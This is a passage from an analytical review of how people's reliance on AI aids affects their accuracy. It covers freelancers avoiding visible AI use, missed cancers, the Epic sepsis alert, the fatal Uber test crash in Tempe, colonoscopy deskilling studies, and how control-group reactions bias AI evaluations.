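where *p* is her confidence in her own answer, *κ* is the AI's accuracy, and *λ* is the penalty she expects for relying on it, measured as a loss of accuracy. With no penalty, she should switch whenever she is less than 85% sure. If she expects a penalty worth 10 percentage points, she will keep any answer she is at least 75% sure of, and lose accuracy on those where she is between 75% and 85% sure. An evaluator who rewarded AI use would also reduce accuracy, because she would then switch when her own answer was the better bet.

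The workers whose switching stayed private also underused the AI. Always taking its answer would have given a score of about 85%. These workers fell about six points short of that, and visibility widened the gap to nearly nine points.

To find out what the workers were afraid of, Almog let them choose a sentence for their public feedback on Upwork, praising their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. The share who chose confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more than average. But Almog had just reminded these workers that heavy use of AI might worry future employers, and that the sentence could help reassure them. The result shows which sentence the workers thought would help, but the reminder may have caused some of their fear.

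Their fear of a penalty was realistic, at least from other workers. When Almog rehired some of them and had them score each other, they marked a person down slightly more for three extra switches than for one wrong answer. They did so even though part of their pay depended on being matched with an accurate partner, and the accuracy figure already included the AI's contribution. In one of the two groups with visible switching, workers held back even though they knew the specialist had heard about their strong track records. In a companion experiment, Almog found that people used AI advice less even when others' opinions of them had no effect on their pay.

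Bernstein's radiologists, by contrast, seemed to agree with the AI somewhat more when its result would stay on file. This may be because their file would show that they had overruled the AI, while the freelancers' profile would show that they had given in to it. If so, a hospital could push its doctors towards or away from an AI's advice by deciding what to log. Bernstein's experiment was too small to settle this.

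### How belief compares with real output

Where researchers have measured both, the AI's output has changed decisions far more than beliefs about the AI have. In Bernstein's study, radiologists missed many more cancers when the AI wrongly marked a case "Normal", and knowing that the AI's result would be kept on file had a much smaller effect. In Gaube's study, the quality of the advice strongly affected physicians' decisions, but its labelled source had almost no effect.

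A rough calculation gives a similar result for the Upwork job. Workers gave up switches on 4.3% of images and lost 2.7 points of accuracy, so each switch was worth about 0.6 of a correct answer. If the switches they made in private were worth as much, the AI's answers raised their accuracy by about 19 points, and visibility reduced that gain by about three points. That share is modest but larger than anything the placebo experiments found, probably because the workers had a real AI and a reason to ignore it.

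The letter task took about 17 minutes and the image job about 30, and both had low stakes, so they are a poor guide to how large these effects are at work. Many participants also doubted the sham AI. In the letter experiment, 37 of the 64 people said afterwards that they had doubted it or not believed in it. Over months in a job, people would find out whether an AI was helping them, so a pure placebo effect should fade. Concern about one's image need not fade, because people would still be evaluated.

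Almog argues that the effect of being watched is probably larger in ordinary workplaces, where nobody tells employees exactly how their manager will judge them. This is plausible, but the effect could also be smaller there, because a manager who has worked with someone for years has much more to go on than an Upwork evaluator who sees two numbers about a stranger. Almog's reassurance about track records was a weak substitute for knowing someone that well. A company could test this on its own staff by randomly varying whether managers see how often each employee accepts the AI's suggestions.

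## How human behaviour, working conditions and AI blind spots combine into missed cases

Relying on an AI does the most harm in the cases the AI gets wrong. Whether that harm cancels the AI's benefit depends on how many such cases there are and how much worse people do on them than they would alone. Both depend partly on working conditions, such as how rare the targets are and how much else people have to do.

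### Two checkers who miss the same cases

Suppose an AI and a radiologist each miss 20% of cancers. If their misses were independent, 4% of cancers would get past both of them. In general, the share that both miss is

*m₁ × m₂ + cov*

where *m₁* and *m₂* are their separate miss rates and *cov* is the covariance between their chances of missing each cancer. The covariance is positive when cancers that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Suppose that half of the cancers are easy and half are hard. The AI misses 2% of the easy ones and 38% of the hard ones, and the radiologist misses 4% and 36%. Each still misses 20% overall, but the covariance is 0.029, so they both miss 6.9%.

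That would happen even if the two never saw each other's work. Working alone, the radiologist would miss 34% of the cancers that the AI misses. If working with the AI raises that share by 32 percentage points, the difference Taib and colleagues found among NHS readers, they will both miss 13.3% of all cancers.

A hospital could reduce the overlap by choosing software that makes different mistakes from its radiologists. But the radiologists could then find more of the software's misses on their own, so relying on it could lead them to miss more cases they would otherwise have caught.

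### When the aid pays for itself

Let *a* be the share of targets that the AI marks, *g* the gain in people's detection rate on those targets, and *d* the loss on the rest. Adding the AI changes sensitivity by

*a·g − (1 − a)·d*

which is positive only if

*a > d/(g + d)*

With *d* = 0.32, from the NHS readers, and *g* = 0.10, the AI has to mark more than about 76% of targets. The gain of 0.10 is invented, and the loss of 0.32 comes from a small test set rich in AI errors. Other values give quite different break-even points:

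| | *d* = 0.10 | *d* = 0.20 | *d* = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 0.05 | 67% | 80% | 86% |
| *g* = 0.10 | 50% | 67% | 76% |
| *g* = 0.20 | 33% | 50% | 62% |

The letter-search experiment by Moher and colleagues gives a rough check on the formula. Circles that were right 75% of the time raised detection from 63% to 89% on circled Ts and lowered it to 42% on the others. If the circles fell on easy and hard Ts alike, the gain *g* was 0.26 and the loss *d* was 0.21. The formula then predicts that sensitivity would rise by about 14 points, and it rose by 15. When the circles were right only 25% of the time, *d* was 0.01. The loss therefore changed with the accuracy of the circles, and a value measured with one AI may be wrong for a better or worse one.

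The gain is limited because an AI can't help people find what they would have found anyway. Alberdi's unaided readers recalled 90% of the cancers that the program marked correctly, so *g* could not have exceeded 0.10 on those cases. But even a small gain is hard to cancel when the AI marks most cancers. If it marks 90% of them and *g* is 0.10, readers' detection rate on the unmarked 10% would have to fall by 90 percentage points to offset the gain.

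### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. The classic evidence is the experiment described earlier, from *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). People looked for tools among other objects in simulated baggage, and the share they missed rose from 7% to 30% as the tools became rarer.

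The effect also occurs in hospitals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. According to a trade-press summary, *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. Some of the difference may come from the setting, since a research session has fewer interruptions than a clinic and no real patients, but the gap is large and the images were the same.

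Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes one explanation, that people who keep answering "no target" get into the habit of giving that answer too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

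Rarity alone doesn't enlarge *d*, because unaided readers also miss rare cancers. But cancer is rarer among the images an AI leaves unmarked than among screening images overall. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women for North American screening. At that rate, an AI that marks 90% of cancers and 10% of healthy women's images would leave about one cancer in every 2,600 unmarked images. A reader who knows this has more reason to expect no cancer in an unmarked image than an unaided reader looking at the same image.

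The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so frequency may not explain the whole gap. But many AI blind spots can also fairly be described as rare, unfamiliar targets.

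### Workload, time and false alarms

*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that heavy workloads make people less vigilant. In the effort model described earlier, they also make each check more demanding. The best evidence that other work worsens over-reliance on a machine is still the cockpit experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Volunteers monitored the automatic system well until they had other tasks to do.

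Time pressure should have a similar effect, but giving people more time may not be enough to undo it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for the prevalence effect. Making people respond more slowly did not help, and neither did having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, improved the detection of rare ones, but they also caused more false alarms.

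False alarms from the AI have mixed effects. If most of its marks are wrong, people may start to dismiss the correct ones, which reduces *g*. Each false mark also takes time to check. But people may also keep searching elsewhere, as Moher's participants did with the poor circles. Frequent false alarms may therefore reduce *d*, unless checking them takes so much time that people stop looking elsewhere.

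Developers often have to choose between false alarms and misses. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviewed seven studies of screening mammography covering 447,676 examinations. At a strict threshold for flagging an image, the pooled shares of false positives and false negatives were about 11% and 0.12%. At a lenient threshold, they were about 72% and 0.02%. Few hospitals would accept a false mark on most healthy women's images to catch one more cancer per 1,000 examinations, so some blind spots will be left in place deliberately.

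### Fewer failures, less practice

A more reliable AI gives people fewer chances to learn what its failures look like. A radiologist might read 5,000 screening examinations a year, of which 17 or 18 are of women with cancer. An AI that marks 80% of the cancers would leave three or four unmarked, and one that marks 95% would leave about one. If the radiologist misses that one too, she may not find out until the woman develops symptoms, if at all. In her experience, therefore, almost every unmarked examination will have been of a woman without cancer.

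Evidence that people pay less attention to a reliable machine is stronger than evidence that they lack practice. In the cockpit experiment, monitoring got worse within about 20 minutes, which seems too fast for a loss of skill. The circuit-board experiment by Cymek and colleagues can't separate lost practice from lost attention. The remedy depends on the cause, because an inattentive person needs a reason to look, while an unpractised one needs examples of the AI's failures and feedback on their own answers.

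A more reliable AI can still be the better choice when people catch a smaller share of its misses. Suppose people catch half of the targets an AI misses when it marks 80% of them, but only a fifth when it marks 95%. The share of targets missed by both the AI and the person still falls from 10% to 4%. A more reliable AI leads to more uncaught errors only if people's checking gets worse faster than the AI improves, as happened at some error rates in the effort model.

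### A sepsis alert that missed two patients in three

People can't compensate for an AI system's blind spot if they don't know about it. The Epic Sepsis Model is a program that alerts hospital staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a later check of 38,455 hospitalisations, in which the program flagged 33% of those with sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly gave no alert for 83% of those without it (its specificity). Only 12% of its alerts were correct.

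Those figures imply that about 7% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis. For every 1,000, that gives roughly:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 66 with sepsis | 22 | 44 |
| 934 without sepsis | 159 | 775 |

A patient's chance of having sepsis was 6.6% before anyone looked at the program's output and 5.4% if the program gave no alert, so doctors had little reason to feel reassured by the absence of an alert.

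Staff could see the false alarms, since each one was an alert about a patient who turned out not to have sepsis. The misses were much harder to notice because they produced no alert. A doctor who recognised sepsis without an alert would know of one miss, but she could not count the patients whom both she and the program had missed. Only a study that followed all the patients could count those.

The validation measured only the program, so it can't show whether the program made anyone less watchful. If staff had learned to ignore the alerts, *d* would have been close to zero and the main harm would have been wasted time.

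The program's performance also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an AUC range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside evaluations (0.5 is no better than chance). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found an AUC of 0.65, below Epic's own range of 0.76 to 0.83. Epic has since released a second version, which did better in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across four health systems. Its performance still varied between institutions, and it produced many false alerts. Doctors who change hospitals or receive an update therefore can't assume that what they have learned about the program's errors still applies.

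*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI is identified as a possible factor. These are allegations, and the article does not establish what went wrong in any case.

### The death in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gave an almost second-by-second account of one fatal failure of a person and a machine in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber was testing a Volvo on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software drove the car, while an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car, travelling at 39 mph, hit and killed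 a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object, standing still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
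| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, standing still | Still looking down |
| 2.5 | Predicts that the bicycle will travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
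| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

The software detected the woman early enough but never predicted where she was going. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it kept treating someone walking steadily across the road as a new object that was standing still or about to travel along a lane. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from crosswalks. But the operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians during tests, and their training included practice with them.

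Uber had also programmed its software to delay its response by one second when it detected an imminent collision, because engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary braking. The software didn't warn the operator during this delay. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision within set limits, not merely to soften the impact. Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, an arrangement Uber made partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, Volvo's system avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

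This left the operator as the last safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed that she had not.

The driver would probably have had time to act if she had been watching. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the woman. The street was lit and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond.

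The brick paving on the road's central strip looked like a path and may have encouraged people to cross there, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk about 115 metres away. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks. The woman also tested positive for methamphetamine, which may have affected her judgement.

Uber's procedures made it less likely that anyone would notice an inattentive operator. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one, after a new tablet made it easier to record the software's behaviour. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. The company had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager.

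The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

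The NTSB calls the operator's long distraction a typical effect of complacency, and notes that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's records show only two incidents in the preceding year and a half in which a test car struck something while driving itself. These facts fit the NTSB's explanation, but one crash can't establish it, because someone who streams television at work might do so in a less reliable car too. Uber checked its recordings infrequently, but had still caught 18 other operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. This is better evidence because the problem evidently went beyond one careless employee, though there is no comparison with how often ordinary drivers use their phones.

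The crash also shows that engineers can rely on the operator while the operator relies on the car. Uber's engineers held back the car's braking because they expected the operator to be watching. The operator presumably looked away because the car usually drove without trouble. Each safeguard might have been adequate if the other had worked, but both were weak at the same moment, and the design made that more likely.

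When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed both the software and the operators' working conditions. The software now kept an object's movement history when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and no longer held back emergency braking. Volvo's own emergency braking also stayed on. Each car again had two people in it. If the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, a camera system alerted them and notified a supervisor.

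## What happens to unaided work and to colleagues

An AI system may change how people work even when they aren't using it. Someone who uses it for some cases may handle the others differently than they otherwise would, and may repeat its wording or adopt its priorities when talking to colleagues. This *spillover* is harder to measure than a change in aided work because the comparison often spans months, during which much else can change.

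The main dispute about how AI use affects unaided work concerns endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies. An endoscopist's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers.

### Fewer adenomas in Poland

Late in 2021, four Polish centres installed software that marks possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopy. It switched on automatically on some dates and off on others, so the same endoscopists worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The comparison excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre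 after installation, while people got used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 28 years' experience.

| | Examinations | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centres. The AI seems helpful only when compared with the new unaided rate, not the old one.

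Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the software left the endoscopists less motivated and less focused without it. They cite Troya's finding of shorter eye travel in colonoscopy and Du-Crow's safety-net experiment with mammograms. But the people in those experiments had software or expected to have it. The Polish endoscopists' detection rate was lower on days when they had no software, so any effect of relying on it would have had to carry over from the days when they did.

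The patients changed too. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, with the odds of finding an adenoma still 31% lower. But the reason for the examination is missing from the records in 37% of cases, so the later patients may still have had fewer adenomas to find.

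Two other details of the results support opposite explanations. Patients with at least one adenoma had 1.9 on average in both periods. A less careful search would probably have lowered that average somewhat, so this detail fits better with a change in the patients. However, the number of advanced adenomas, the more serious kind, did not fall per examination. If advanced adenomas are also easier to see, this is consistent with endoscopists overlooking small growths. Neither detail is decisive in a sample of this size.

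The fall also depends heavily on a few people. The five female endoscopists' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The statistical model allowed for endoscopists having different detection rates, but apparently not for their rates changing by different amounts, so the reported interval is probably too narrow.

### No lasting change in Norway

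In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. (Mori is also an author of the Polish study.) Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp they judged to be at least 5 mm across. This measure doesn't require a laboratory report, but it counts some polyps that are not adenomas and leaves out small adenomas.

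| Share of examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

While it was on, the AI helped the less experienced group but made no significant difference to the experienced group. Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

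The apparent lasting gain, to 36.3%, comes mostly from a change in who did the examinations. Three of the seven less experienced endoscopists did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, and these three had found the fewest polyps at the start. If each endoscopist had done the same share of the examinations as in the first phase, the final rate would have been about 30%. Pedersen and colleagues' own model, which allows for differences between endoscopists, gives an *odds ratio* of 1.03 for the last phase against the first, where 1 means no change in the odds of finding a polyp.

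There may still have been a small loss despite that figure. It apparently isn't adjusted for differences between the patients, who were older in the last phase and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, both of which were associated with more polyps in this study. The less experienced endoscopists had also gained about 17 months of practice between the two phases. If they would otherwise have improved, staying at the same level is a kind of loss. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies, so perhaps they would have improved little anyway.

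The experienced group is the better comparison with Poland, because its patients changed less and its members were long past training. Three of its six members found polyps more often in the last phase than in the first, and the other three found them less often.

### How far the studies disagree

The two studies' estimates differ less than their significance results suggest. Only the Polish study found a significant fall, with an odds ratio after AI use of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For Norway's experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A rough test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.07. If the two outcome measures respond alike, a fall from 28% to anywhere between 23% and 26% would be compatible with both studies.

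If the difference is real, timing might explain it. The Polish study measured unaided work while the endoscopists were still using AI on other days, and the Norwegian study measured it after they had stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once people stop using it. The Norwegian veterans may also never have relied on the AI much. It did not help them find more polyps, so losing access to it may have made little difference.

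A third study makes timing less convincing as a full explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) describes a centre where half of the examination rooms had AI from 2021 to 2023. As in Poland, endoscopists did some examinations without AI while it was in use for others, but the unaided detection rate did not decline over the three years. The analysis covers 4,712 examinations, half of them with AI, by 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

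Okumura and colleagues grouped the endoscopists by their detection rates before the AI arrived. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations kept improving in their unaided work, and those below 25% showed no significant change. The researchers plotted a running total of each endoscopist's results, case by case, so that a change in performance appears as a change in the curve's slope. This method suits detecting a gradual decline, but a study of the later trend could miss a drop that happened within weeks of the AI's arrival and then levelled off, as may have happened in Poland.

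Three years is also long enough for other training or better equipment to offset a loss, and the study had no group of endoscopists who never used AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, adds that some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI system. The editorial wrongly says that the fall in the Polish study came after the AI was withdrawn and was worst among less experienced endoscopists. The AI was still in use, and all 19 endoscopists were experienced.

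The three studies together make a large, general loss of skill unlikely, but a modest loss is still possible, at least while people are switching between aided and unaided work.

### Learning with the AI from the start

Experienced workers can lose a skill they already have, while beginners who train with AI might never acquire it, or might acquire it faster. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each of six endoscopists in Kraków did independently and without AI. Three had trained with AI and three without, and each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies during training.

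Trainees who had learned with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flatter and easier to miss (12.5% against 7.1%). They seem to have taken about a minute longer to inspect the bowel, though the time was missing for 38% of examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues think the trainees learned from the software's alerts to inspect the bowel thoroughly. They suggest that even false alarms may have helped, because trainees had to look closely to reject them.

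This is a plausible way for an AI to improve unaided work. A trainee who overlooks a polyp learns of it immediately when the AI draws a box around it, and without the AI she might never find out. But six people are far too few to establish the effect. The reported confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 points, accounts for variation among the 6,000 patients but not among the six endoscopists. Trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36% in one study that Orzeszko and colleagues cite. If rates among endoscopists like these typically vary by about 5 points around their average, the difference between two randomly chosen groups of three would have a standard error of about 4 points, so a gap of 5 points could easily arise by chance.

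The six were also not randomly assigned to their training. Different mentors taught them, and the researchers had no record of how well they detected adenomas during training. The three who trained with AI may simply have been more careful people.

### A lost skill or a changed habit

The Polish paper has "deskilling" in its title, but a lower detection rate can mean either that people have lost a skill or that they still have it and use it differently. An endoscopist who has lost the skill will look at a small, flat adenoma and fail to recognise it, however hard she tries. One who has changed her habits may withdraw the camera a little faster or spend less time checking behind the folds of the bowel, but could do as well as before if she chose to.

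Skills usually fade slowly, get worse with longer disuse, and need practice to recover. A habit can change within days and change back as quickly, and a reminder or a reward might be enough to restore the old one. If the Polish fall was a real effect of the AI, a changed habit is the more likely cause, because a few dozen AI-aided examinations seem unlikely to erase decades of experience. The analysed data contain an average of 39 such examinations per endoscopist, and each endoscopist had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They also kept practising, since nearly half of their examinations in the second period were unaided, and they still looked at the bowel themselves when the AI was on.

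The Norwegian result fits this reading, because endoscopists could have regained a habit after the AI was gone. It is equally consistent with no effect. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each endoscopist spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether habits changed.

The cause matters for choosing a remedy, though not for patients, since a missed adenoma is equally dangerous either way. Regular unaided practice would protect a skill, but the Polish endoscopists were already getting that. To correct a habit, a clinic would do better to track how long people spend on unaided examinations and how much they find.

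Colonoscopy is also a mild test of whether people lose skill from lack of practice, because the software points out possible polyps but the endoscopist still has to look for them. A language model can write a whole program or letter, so the user may skip the work that would have kept her in practice. Her skill could therefore be at greater risk, and a finding that endoscopists kept their skills would not show that programmers or writers keep theirs.

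### From ChatGPT into conversation

Using a language model can also affect what people say afterwards. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), 97 people on an American university campus answered five customer complaints with ChatGPT's help. Hidden instructions, assigned at random, made ChatGPT either warm and empathetic or formal. Each person then talked face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used. The interviewer asked about the task and how a team should approach it, not about the AI.

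People who discuss complaints will use some of the same words as ChatGPT whatever it wrote. To allow for this, the researchers counted how many words in each of a person's utterances had appeared in that person's own session, and how many had appeared in the session of somebody who had used the other version. The averages were 3.00 and 2.79 words per utterance (p = 0.02). The difference remained when the researchers removed every utterance that mentioned the AI.

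The extra overlap amounts to about one word in every five utterances. Riedl and colleagues put it at roughly one word in a typical 20-word utterance, which is hard to reconcile with those averages. They also regard it as automatic adoption of the AI's language, but a simpler explanation is that people may be reporting what they did. Someone who has just sent five apologetic replies will naturally say "sorry" when describing how to answer complaints, even if the AI hasn't changed how she speaks in general.

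The experiment shows that a language model's style can carry over into a conversation in which the model takes no part. It did not measure whether the interviewer then adopted that style, or whether people did better or worse work afterwards.

### A voice in the team

In Riedl's second experiment, 69 people in 20 teams spent 40 minutes on a puzzle by video call, working out which arrangements of gems put a curse on a treasure chest. A voice introduced as an AI assistant interrupted at fixed times with messages the researchers had recorded beforehand. Some teams heard useful hints and others heard misleading or irrelevant ones, in either a human-sounding or a robotic voice.

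The researchers tracked what the teams called each object before and after the assistant named it, and compared this with objects that it had not just mentioned. Across all teams, the share of mentions that used the assistant's term for a central part of the puzzle rose by about 6 percentage points. The effect varied a good deal between versions:

| Change in use of the assistant's terms | Human-sounding voice | Robotic voice |
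|---|---|---|
| Useful hints | +15 points | +6 points |
| Useless hints | +11 points | −1 point |

Teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned. This is to be expected when the message is a useful hint, but a misleading message could also steer the discussion and use up time the team needed for something else.

Riedl and colleagues argue that mere exposure drives these effects, whatever people think of the AI. The effects did occur even though participants generally did not trust the assistant and 77% did not consider it part of the team. But the researchers report no comparison between participants who trusted it and those who did not, so the experiment can't show that distrust made no difference. The table suggests that people's opinion of the assistant did matter, because teams with a useless robotic voice never adopted its terms for the central parts of the puzzle.

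The pattern was different for less important objects, such as the gems themselves. Teams with useless hints used the assistant's terms about 11 points more often after hearing them, while teams with useful hints used them about 16 points less often. Riedl and colleagues interpret the increase as influence that people weren't guarding against. That would not explain the decrease, and with ten teams in each group, the pattern could easily change if the study were repeated.

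The assistant may also have affected how the teams got on. Teams whose useless assistant had a human-sounding voice rarely said "we", while those whose useless assistant had a robotic voice seemed closest, judging by their pronouns. The researchers think this is because a robotic outsider is easy to unite against. With five teams in each condition, one talkative or friendly team could produce much of that difference.

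Every participant heard the assistant directly, so this experiment can't show whether an AI's user influences a colleague who has never used it. It also included no teams without an assistant. Riedl and colleagues accept that a printed instruction sheet would probably have had similar effects.

Shared wording is mostly harmless and can make teamwork easier. A shared focus is riskier when people are supposed to check each other's work. If an AI's remark leads two colleagues to focus on the same part of a problem, they will tend to overlook the same things elsewhere.

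An AI can also affect colleagues who have never talked to it or about it, as it did the overloaded code reviewers at the software company that He et al. studied.

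## How these changes distort comparisons of people with and without AI

Researchers usually measure how much an AI helps by comparing people who have it with people who don't. The comparison is fair only if the people without it work as they would if there were no AI. The Polish endoscopists may not have, since they found fewer adenomas in their unaided examinations after the software arrived. People in other control groups may try harder because they know they lack the AI, or may refuse to do the work at all.

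### What the difference contains

Let *B* be how well people do a job when no AI is involved and nobody compares them with people who have one. In a study, the AI group scores

*B + T + E*

where *T* is the effect of using the tool and *E* is the effect of expecting its help. The control group scores

*B + C*

where *C* is its reaction to having no AI. The measured difference between the groups is therefore

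*D = T + E − C*

Suppose that a tool raises the detection rate by 4 percentage points and that users' expectations of it have no effect. If the control group is discouraged by having no AI and does 3 points worse than usual, the measured gain will be 7 points. If the control group tries harder to make up for having no AI (the John Henry effect) and does 3 points better than usual, the measured gain will be 1 point.

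*T* includes changes that the AI's output causes in how people search and judge, such as ending a search too soon. Those changes will also happen in ordinary use, so they belong in the estimate. *E* belongs in the estimate only if it lasts. *C* doesn't belong in it, because a clinic that gives everyone the AI has no control group.

The placebo experiments suggest that *E* is close to zero when people think an AI is improving their abilities. *E* may be negative when they expect the AI to do part of the work, as with the readers who searched less of a mammogram before the marks appeared. *C* is harder to measure because it requires a second control group who don't know that anyone else has an AI.

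### Why the control group usually knows

In a drug trial, the control group takes a dummy pill, and nobody knows who has the real drug. Both groups then have the same expectations, so *E* cancels out and *C* disappears. This rarely works with AI, because users can see the help it gives. Budzyń and colleagues note that they could not have hidden the AI from the endoscopists, who saw its marks on the screen.

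Giving the control group a sham AI solves the problem only when the AI is supposed to work out of sight, as in the placebo experiments. If the sham has to mark images, random marks would mislead the people reading them and accurate marks would help them. Either way, the control group's results would not measure how well people perform without AI.

Hiding group assignments from the people who score the results is easier than hiding them from participants. It stops the scorers from favouring one group, but it doesn't stop participants from reacting to the group they are in. Random assignment doesn't stop this either, because participants react after they learn their group.

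| Design | What remains besides the tool's effect |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of people to AI or no AI | *E* and *C* |
| The same people work with AI on some tasks and without it on others, at random | *E* and *C*, and habits carried over from the aided tasks |
| The same people before and after they get the AI | *E*, and anything else that changed in the meantime |
| Sham AI for the control group | The effect of the sham's own output, and *E* and *C* for anyone who sees through it |

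### Better or worse, depending on the baseline

The Polish endoscopists' detection rate with AI was 25.3%. This was about 3 points lower than their unaided rate before AI was introduced (28.4%) and about 3 points higher than their unaided rate afterwards (22.4%).

Each baseline has a different weakness. The earlier examinations took place before the endoscopists had used the AI, but the mix of patients later changed. The unaided examinations from the same months involved more similar patients, but by then the endoscopists may have got used to help. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that it is unclear whether the centres assigned all those later unaided patients by the random schedule.

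The early rate may also have been high by chance. Detection fell by 8.4 and 12.1 percentage points at the two centres with the highest starting rates, 29.4% and 39.7%, and by less at the two that started at about 22%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist who commented on the study for GI & Hepatology News, said his own rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset. Pooling results from 19 endoscopists reduces this chance variation but doesn't remove it.

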